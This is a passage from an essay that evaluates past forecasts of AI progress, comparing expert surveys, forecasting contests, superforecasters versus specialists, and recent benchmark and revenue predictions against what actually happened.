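That excuse doesn't apply to the milestones that ChatGPT reached. ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey closed, and judges ruled that it met five milestones that no earlier system had. The researchers' median forecasts had put those five milestones four to ten years away. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 group expected milestones to be reached and the actual order.

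Alexander suspected that the same kind of people did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because many of them were choosing a wait that sounded about right for the problem's difficulty, rather than predicting a date. They would say three years for something easy, five to ten for something harder, and fifty for something very hard. If people say "seven years" whenever anyone asks, and the thing happens in 2023, the answers given in 2016 will be right and those given in 2022 will be six years too late.

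If people were predicting fixed dates, the dates should have stayed the same between the surveys unless there was news. If they were giving the same number of years each time, every date should have moved six years later. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between these outcomes.

Some of that movement was sensible, since the 2021 date for laundry-folding had already passed by 2022. The researchers also made their mathematics forecasts much earlier in response to progress. Their date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students, moved from 2051 to 2027, and their date for proving publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. Alexander's explanation therefore can't account for all of the changes.

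The 2016 result still doesn't clearly show skill. The researchers correctly predicted the total number of milestones met, but did little better than a uniform guess on individual ones, and a similar group later got the total wrong too. No obvious change in technical method explains that later error, since ChatGPT was another scaled-up language model.

### How wording moved the answers

The two halves of the 2016 sample were asked logically equivalent questions but often gave different answers. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), researchers who were asked for a date gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance within 40 years, while those who were asked for its chance within 40 years said 30 percent.

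The wording of the question also affected forecasts for some narrow milestones. Researchers asked when AI would have a 50 percent chance of composing a top-forty song said in ten years, while those asked for the probability of it happening within ten years said 27.5 percent. Levermore checked ten milestones and found that asking for probabilities instead of dates produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

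The wording of the question matters a good deal for the history essay, which was Alexander's favourite example of a forecast that came true on time. The 2023 date came only from the researchers who were asked for dates. The others gave the essay a 25 percent chance by 2026 and didn't reach 50 percent until 2036. Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which wording produces better forecasts, so they averaged the two sets of answers and published a date of 2026. The forecast was exactly right, three years too late or thirteen years too late, depending on which of these dates you use.

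Asking about jobs instead of tasks made the biggest difference to the forecasts. Grace's team defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour as the point when they could do so for every occupation. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation shouldn't come later. But the averaged forecasts gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving within 45 years, and full automation a 50 percent chance within 122 years.

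Some of this gap may come from how the questions were asked rather than from confusion. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that people answering the jobs question had first considered several specific occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of difficulties that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Also, only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but neither difference shows which date to believe.

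These effects persisted in later surveys. In 2023, the 50 percent date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among researchers asked for dates and 34 years away among those asked for probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed those answers and combined the questions about tasks and jobs into a single forecast. That gave a 50 percent date of 2073, compared with the widely reported 2047 for tasks alone. Adamczewski advised against quoting any single year because the researchers disagreed so much. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1 percent chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent.

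Part of the disagreement had little to do with technical expertise. Seniority and citation count didn't predict when a researcher in the 2016 survey expected high-level machine intelligence, but the region where they had gone to university did. Those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

### From 2060 to 2047 in a year

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of existing hardly changed. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, reports a date of 2060 from a separate survey in 2019, and Grace's team got 2060 again in 2022. By October 2023 the date had moved to 2047.

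Grace's team had widened the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, which might have brought in people with different views, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. The obvious cause of the earlier forecasts is the year of news that began with ChatGPT, though it affected distant forecasts much more than near ones. Forecasts for the narrow milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

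The thirteen-year change may have been right after such an eventful year, since people should revise their forecasts when they learn something important. But the date had moved strangely little before then. The language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, between the second and third surveys, and made no visible difference to the date.

The enthusiasts who forecast on Metaculus made most of their revision before the researchers began theirs, but they reversed much of it along the way. Alexander describes a question there about a less demanding kind of general AI. The predicted date fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about fifteen years for no clear reason, then dropped sharply again in April 2022. Most commenters attributed the last drop to Google's PaLM, a larger language model that mainly confirmed existing trends. ChatGPT hardly affected the date.

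Agreement across three surveys in a row therefore doesn't make the date of about 2060 reliable. The 2022 respondents hadn't noticed several things that AI could already do. Most respondents also had no special interest in the question. In 2023, only 7.6 percent said they had thought a great deal about when machines would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues list the disagreement and the wording effects as signs that these researchers aren't accurate forecasters across the range of questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its results were still to come when the *FAQ* appeared.

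### The forecasts that came due in 2026

The ten-year forecasts from 2016 came due in the middle of 2026. There are two sets because of the wording effect. Researchers who estimated each milestone's probability of being feasible within ten years expected about 13 of the 32 by then. Those who estimated dates gave at least an even chance to 28 of the 32, and their probabilities add up to about 18 expected milestones.

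Alexander counted eleven milestones as already met by June 2023, and later events can't undo them. The evidence is strongest for poker, where Pluribus beat professionals, and for answering questions in ordinary language, which anyone could check by using ChatGPT. Sorting long lists is more doubtful, because the question called for a system that learned to sort without being given the form of the solution. The lower forecast of 13 required only two more milestones to be met in the remaining three years, and the higher forecast required seven.

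The other 21 milestones need new judgments, and it is much harder to show that a milestone is not feasible than to show that it is. If a laboratory in 2026 could build the world's best Angry Birds player within a year, the researchers who gave that a 90 percent chance were right, even if no laboratory has tried.

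## Forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022: specialists, superforecasters and the public

The surveys covered only machine-learning researchers, and nobody rewarded them for being right. Forecasting contests in 2021 and 2022 partly fixed both problems. The organisers paid people for accurate forecasts, and in the largest contest specialists and superforecasters spent months on the same list of questions.

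### Four benchmarks, one year later

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on Hypermind, a site where people earn money by forecasting well. Between 60 and 70 people entered and predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a spread of probabilities as well as a best guess, so Steinhardt could check whether they were overconfident.

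Two of the benchmarks are for language models. MATH consists of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. Computer science undergraduates got between 40 and 90 percent of them right, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. The best model got about 7 percent when the benchmark appeared in January 2021. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in a wide range of academic and professional subjects. Random guessing scores about 25 percent, an expert in each subject would score about 90, and GPT-3 had reached 44.

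The other two test computer vision. Systems have to recognise what is happening in a video (Something Something v2) or identify small pictures that someone has altered to fool them (adversarial CIFAR-10).

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
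| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A 90 percent interval should contain the result nine times out of ten. Two of the four results fell outside their intervals. If the results were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have about a 5 percent chance of missing two or more. But MATH and MMLU scores tend to rise together, so bad luck is somewhat more plausible than that figure suggests.

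The error on MATH was very large. The forecasters had thought that any score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely, and they hadn't expected 52 percent until 2025, so the result came about three years early. It was published on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If it had come a day later, the forecast for the following year would still have been much too low, because it was just 21 percent for June 2023.

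"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, had given people a reason to expect slow progress. It reported that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50.3 percent, used some of both. It was a very large language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, and it wrote out its working and took the most common answer from many attempts. Minerva still belongs to the era of scaled-up language models on the rough list used here, so the very poor MATH forecast counts against the first claim, that forecasts should be good within an era.

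However, the forecasters overestimated progress on the altered pictures, which test how robust a system is rather than how much it can do. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety-related properties lagged.

### Blaming the forecasters

These forecasters may not have tried very hard. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, or about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities, so some intervals may have been narrower than the forecasters wanted.

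Steinhardt could check both excuses because he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They could use any spread of probabilities. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they had seen only about a one in four chance of a higher score even four years later.

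Eli Lifland, another forecaster in the contest, thought the software's limit might explain the miss on MMLU but not the one on MATH. Even without that limit, Lifland would probably have given less than a 5 percent chance to a MATH score that high.

In hindsight, a better method would have been to look at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. The best score on LAMBADA, a language test, rose from 7 percent to 49 percent within a year. A few examples like that would have justified a much wider range for MATH, even for forecasters with no idea how someone might solve the problems.

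We don't know whether specialists would have done better in 2021, because hardly any of them published a forecast. But when Steinhardt saw the contest's forecasts for MATH, he said they predicted faster progress than he expected, and he believed he already expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. If he was right about his colleagues, the typical researcher would have underestimated progress by even more than the forecasters did.

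Steinhardt's next forecasts were much better. In mid-2022 he registered predictions for the following summer, and the results fell near the middle of his expected range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters in his follow-up contest underestimated progress again. Steinhardt, a specialist, may have learned more from the earlier shock than the crowd did, but the evidence is only one person's forecasts on two related questions.

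The Hypermind forecasters were experienced generalists who forecast for money. Later accounts often call them "superforecasters", but not all of them had earned that title in Tetlock's tournaments, so the contest is only indirect evidence about superforecasters.

### Misses in both directions on Metaculus

Steinhardt's contest covered four benchmarks. A broader set of questions gives a less one-sided picture. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, where most forecasters are enthusiasts. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. They covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

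The site's combined forecasts had an average logarithmic score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better on Metaculus, and spreading probability evenly over the whole permitted range scores zero, so the forecasts were only slightly better than knowing nothing.

The comparison with 2.17 is a bit unfair to the AI forecasters. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, and Open Philanthropy used the last forecast before closing. On a typical Metaculus question, people can keep updating their forecasts until much closer to when the answer is known.

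About 70 percent of the forecasts beat the even spread. This is better than it may sound, because even a perfect forecaster wouldn't beat it every time. For example, someone who knows the exact odds for the total of two dice will give 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 less probability than an even spread does, and one of those totals comes up a third of the time.

Taken together, Metaculus users' forecasts showed no lean towards optimism or pessimism, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They were also slightly too optimistic about the economic indicators, though that could have been chance.

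Open Philanthropy's analysis offers reasons to doubt that the results show AI getting better at tests faster than it was affecting the world. Some of the questions were easy to score but didn't measure AI progress very well. One of the hardware measures was the combined power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend on when conference deadlines fall.

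Forecasts on questions that took about two years to resolve scored no worse than those on questions that took less than one. If accuracy simply fell as the time to resolution grew, the two-year forecasts should have scored worse. Either the periods were too short for the decline to show, or most of the difficulty of forecasting was already present in the first year.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

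Unlike those two contests, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allowed a direct comparison between specialists and generalists. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate, biology or catastrophic risk in general.

The institute wanted to know how likely these people thought various catastrophes were, and whether they could change one another's minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. In the third stage the institute merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw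 what the other teams had said. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them in writing.

Everyone answered the main questions about catastrophes. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and the price of green hydrogen. They could answer more of these.

The institute offered money for accuracy and for arguments that helped other people forecast better. It couldn't wait to check forecasts for dates after 2030, so it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say, and those who came closest earned more. This method rewards people for understanding the others' views, but it doesn't show whether those views are right.

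The Forecasting Research Institute reported that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons, and are the best evidence from this period on whether specialists beat skilled amateurs.

### Four AI outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute singled out four results in AI. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the institute's figures for the probability each group gave to what happened.

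| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In every case, the specialists gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. They still didn't do well, because they gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance.

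Minerva's MATH score appeared within the tournament's first month, and participants could change their forecasts until the end of October. The superforecasters still underestimated AI progress, even though they had just seen it exceed skilled forecasters' predictions by a wide margin.

The two groups' central forecasts may not have been far apart. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, quotes the tournament report as finding little or no difference between more and less worried participants on the three benchmarks for 2030. People can agree on the most likely score and still disagree about extreme ones. Suppose two forecasters both expect a score of 60 percent, with bell-shaped uncertainty around it, but one has a standard deviation of 10 points and the other has 20. The first gives a score of 80 or more a 2 percent chance and the second gives it a 16 percent chance, so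 the second will look much wiser if progress turns out to be fast.

Both groups' forecasts of AI training costs were also far too low. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. According to a 2023 leak cited by Astral Codex Ten, training GPT-4 cost $63 million. For 2030, the two groups' forecasts were only about $100 million to $180 million, according to a Planned Obsolescence post. Commenters on that post who had read the full tournament report pointed out that the specialists had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after talking to the other participants.

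That last detail is some evidence against the idea that discussion improves forecasts, and against the claim that spending is easier to predict than ideas. Forecasters didn't need to foresee an invention to predict that companies might spend much more on a method that was working.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The gold medal was the biggest surprise of the four. The two groups' Brier scores for it are:

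- Specialists: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84
- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

The logarithmic penalties are:

- Specialists: −ln(0.086) = 2.45
- Superforecasters: −ln(0.023) = 3.77

Both groups did far worse than a forecast of 50 percent, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. The specialists' lead is clearer on the logarithmic score, because they gave the gold medal almost four times the probability that the other group did.

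Bad luck could explain one miss, since an event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. It is a less convincing explanation here because the superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the other three outcomes.

Forecasters on Metaculus also overestimated how long AI would take to win a gold medal at the Olympiad. After Minerva's result in the summer of 2022, their forecast moved from about ten years away to about seven, but AI systems took only three.

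Two well-known writers on AI risk had also made forecasts, in a public exchange over the winter of 2021–22. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an 8 percent chance of an AI gold medal by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would be able to win one by the end of 2025. They had been arguing about whether AI progress is smooth, as Christiano thought, or comes in sudden jumps, and had looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ.

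Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expected the outcome, but Yudkowsky's forecast was closer. If the forecasts are taken as exactly 8 percent for Christiano and 16 percent for Yudkowsky, their Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.71. The outcome was only twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so it is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's general view.

The systems that reached gold were reasoning models, which emerged about two years after the tournament ended. That fits the claim that forecasts fail when the method changes. But gold was also the hardest of the four targets, and forecasters had already been badly wrong about MATH in 2022 without any such change.

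### Level overall, behind on AI

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The institute found no statistically significant difference.

How can superforecasters be level overall and so far behind on AI? The climate questions suggest an answer.

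| Outcome in 2024 | Result | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Both groups overestimated these technologies, the specialists more so. The superforecasters tended to predict slower change in both climate technology and AI. This made their forecasts more accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate for language models, and averaging across subjects hides both effects.

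People who have forecast many new technologies learn to discount the excitement about them. Most of the time this is a good habit, because new technologies usually disappoint the people who are excited about them. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, reported that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Some sceptics also pointed out that the internet had done less for economic growth than people had predicted.

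The superforecasters treated AI as one more overpromised technology, which was reasonable given the evidence of the previous decades. It would have been hard to tell from the track record alone that this case was different. Specialists had a better chance of noticing because they were more likely to have looked at what the models could do.

The number of questions also matters. If we treat each of the four AI outcomes as a yes-or-no question, the specialists' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. If the groups had tied on the other 34 questions, that gap of 0.24 would shrink to about 0.025 over all 38. Many of the remaining questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of certain weapons. Forecasters' scores barely differ on such questions, because a forecast of 1 percent and a forecast of 3 percent both get a Brier score of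 nearly zero.

Where there was plenty of past data, the two groups mostly agreed from the start. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of how often the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency. Both groups looked at how often it had done so before and continued the pattern.

The public did much worse than either group. The institute had recruited educated people online for comparison, and they scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Specialists therefore did far better than people with no practice, but no better overall than practised generalists.

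The public may have done worse partly because they were unfamiliar with probabilities. On the questions about human extinction, their estimates were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, so it's hard to read their numbers as considered beliefs. They also hadn't spent months discussing the questions in teams. The 1.82 figure covers all subjects together, so it doesn't measure how far behind they were on AI.

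### Many forecasts against one

Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between specialists and superforecasters did. When the institute took the median of many participants' answers, the result was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a gain more than five times the largest gap between groups.

The arithmetic behind this is simple for the Brier score. If a group's average probability is p̄, its individual forecasts are pᵢ, and the outcome is y, then

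(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the score of the averaged forecast. The first term on the right is the average of the individual scores, and the second measures how much the forecasters disagree. So the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more.

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 percent, and it happens. Their scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The average of their forecasts is 50 percent, which scores 0.25. The difference, 0.06, equals the variance of the three forecasts. The institute used the median rather than the mean, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the median also lets errors in opposite directions offset each other.

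Superforecasters are still more accurate than regular forecasters when each group's forecasts are combined. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cites Brier scores from general forecasting tournaments of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. Comparisons between groups also have to combine each group's forecasts in the same way. In one often-cited contest, amateur forecasters beat intelligence analysts, but a purpose-built formula combined the amateurs' forecasts, while the analysts' came from an internal prediction market with little trading. The formula may explain part of the amateurs' win.

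Individually, the tournament's participants beat neither trend extrapolation nor a forecast of "no change". The median of their forecasts didn't beat trend extrapolation either, though there was weak evidence that it beat "no change".

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If a hundred people all say 10 percent and the event happens, the second term in the formula is zero and the group is as wrong as each of its members. The forecast of 12.7 percent on MATH already combined the views of dozens of people. Adding more people wouldn't have helped unless they had a different view of language models. Similarly, the Metaculus questions each had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and those with more forecasters had no better scores.

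### How much weight the AI result can bear

The specialists' lead on AI rests on four outcomes, and these aren't four separate tests, because better language models drove all of them.

By a rough calculation, the specialists gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The ratios for MMLU, QuALITY and the gold medal were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress. If the outcomes amount to a single observation, the odds are closer to 3 to 1. The true odds are somewhere in between, probably nearer 3 to 1.

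The sample of specialists was small too. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 88 superforecasters but only about 30 AI specialists who answered the questions about AI catastrophe. Participants got a random selection of the shorter-run questions, so some benchmark forecasts may come from even fewer people.

It isn't clear how much expertise the specialists had. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and felt at least as well informed about AI risk as the specialists in the same discussions. Each participant saw only a small fraction of the others, so McCluskey could easily have missed some experts, and the sample did include well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories. Two analysts had used applicants' publications and work history to judge whether they had serious standing in a field related to catastrophic risk,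 and a third settled any disagreements. Applicants could meet that standard without expertise in machine learning.

The specialists were also an unusual group. About 42 percent of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about powerful AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The specialists were also more likely to drop out before the end, at 51 percent compared with 19 percent. Readers highlighted these figures from the report in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

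This leaves two explanations for the specialists' lead. They may have understood the technology better, or they may have already believed that AI was about to advance quickly and happened to be right. The same problem came up with the AGI researchers in the old database of predictions. Separating the explanations would require comparing machine-learning researchers who don't worry about AI with people who worry about AI but don't work on it, and the published results don't include that comparison.

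The results also don't show whether talking to each other helped. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had answered the shorter-run questions both early and late for the institute to measure whether the groups converged. They clearly did not converge on the long-run questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proved wrong. In support of this, the participants who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

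### Accuracy now and beliefs about 2100

The short-run results don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The specialists gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 0.38 percent. The institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' views on long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and concern were all close to zero.

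That finding covers accuracy on every subject, so it mostly isn't about AI. Someone could predict hydrogen prices and weapons treaties very well and still have no useful predictions about language models. Comparing accuracy on only the AI questions would be more relevant, but it would again have the problem of the four related outcomes.

The two groups' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive were also closer together than their forecasts of risk. For AI defined by a long list of abilities, the specialists' date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed mostly about what would happen once such systems existed, and benchmark scores give little evidence about that.

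The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The specialists put the chance at 9 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent, almost the same as their forecasts for the Olympiad gold medal.

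## Forecasts made since late 2024 for the next year or two

Since late 2024, several groups have forecast AI progress only a year or two ahead, and the dates for many of those forecasts have already passed. A crowd of enthusiasts predicted benchmark scores well and revenue badly. Events soon overtook one forecast by a panel that included many specialists.

### Five benchmarks at the end of 2025

The AI Digest survey was collecting forecasts by mid-December 2024, and 421 people answered it. Most had five years or less of experience in AI, and they tended to expect fast progress. Ninety percent expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10 percent chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction.

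Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. The last column below shows the forecast rise as a percentage of the actual rise, so 100 percent would be a perfect forecast. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a system starts with and 1 is a score set by human experts.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise as share of actual rise |
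|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | Hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

These forecasts were far better than the 2021 contest's first-year forecasts for MATH and MMLU.

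The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast was almost exactly right.

The early group's error somewhat supports the claim that forecasts are poor when the method changes. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so these forecasters had seen the new method and still underestimated it. The later group had seen one more result and slightly overreacted to it.

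Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained it, and the average was 81 percent. So these respondents' confidence was about right, at least on five related questions in a single year. Each benchmark had fewer than 150 usable ranges.

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen forecasters had written down and found two likely causes. Some hadn't extrapolated from earlier scores, and others thought companies wouldn't disclose high scores because they might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

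On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the crowd predicted too high a score. People argued that companies tuned their models specifically for this test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI thought these were good arguments and was slightly puzzled that the score hadn't ended up closer to 90 percent.

The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the year-end score came from a noticeably different test.

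### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The other half of the survey was about AI's effects and dangers. OpenAI rates its own models for several kinds of risk, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would go up.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
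| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | It rose |
| OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | It rose |
| OpenAI's model autonomy rating rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | It rose |

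The three probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, and OpenAI decided the outcomes by rating itself. The main error was on biological and similar weapons, where forecasters didn't expect models to give much useful help to someone with only basic training.

The biggest surprise was annualised revenue, which is what a company would take in over a year at its current rate. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Only 58 percent of respondents' 80 percent ranges contained the result.

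Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. These outcomes also depend on more than what the models can do. Revenue depends on customers, and answers to the polling question depend on people's other worries, since someone can be quite anxious about AI and still think the cost of living is a bigger problem.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, was also much too pessimistic about revenue. Cotra was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores, whereas the crowd's median was too low on four of the five benchmarks. People are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

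### Early and late believers

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, averaging 0.059 against −0.014. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 39 percent of the time.

The forecasters didn't all agree. On FrontierMath, for example, those who expected human-level AI sooner also expected a higher score. But two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who had forecast in the 2021 contest and expected general AI in about 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards general AI.

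In the survey, people who expected human-level AI later than 2030, the crowd's median date, forecast benchmarks just as accurately as the others. The accuracy of the benchmark forecasts therefore supports those later dates just as much as 2030, though the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggested that, on a naive reading, it puts the world on track for 2030. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to people's views about the distant future.

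### How fast the *AI 2027* scenario is coming true

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of that year. The scenario contained many specific numbers, which the group began grading as soon as 2025 ended.

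The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on these quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. It gives each quantity a multiplier, where 1 means it moved at the predicted pace and 0.5 means it moved half as fast.

OpenAI's market value is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April. The scenario predicted it would reach $500 billion two months later, in June. It took six months, until October, so it grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

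The overall figure of 58 to 66 percent comes from averaging the multipliers within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across the categories. Treating all 15 predictions equally instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

The second method gives a higher median because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace. The authors preferred the first because they were more interested in what computing power would let AI do than in how much of it companies would buy. That choice is reasonable, but it lowers the median by nearly 20 points. The difference also fits the idea that steady spending is easier to predict than its results.

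Results in the other categories were mixed:

- SWE-bench Verified was well behind. The scenario had a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, up from 72, and the best real score was 74.5.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. So revenue can be forecast well, even though the AI Digest crowd missed it badly.
- The length of coding task that AI could complete was on pace by one measure (1.04) and behind by another (0.66). The lower figure compares it with a graph that the authors had published with an error in it.

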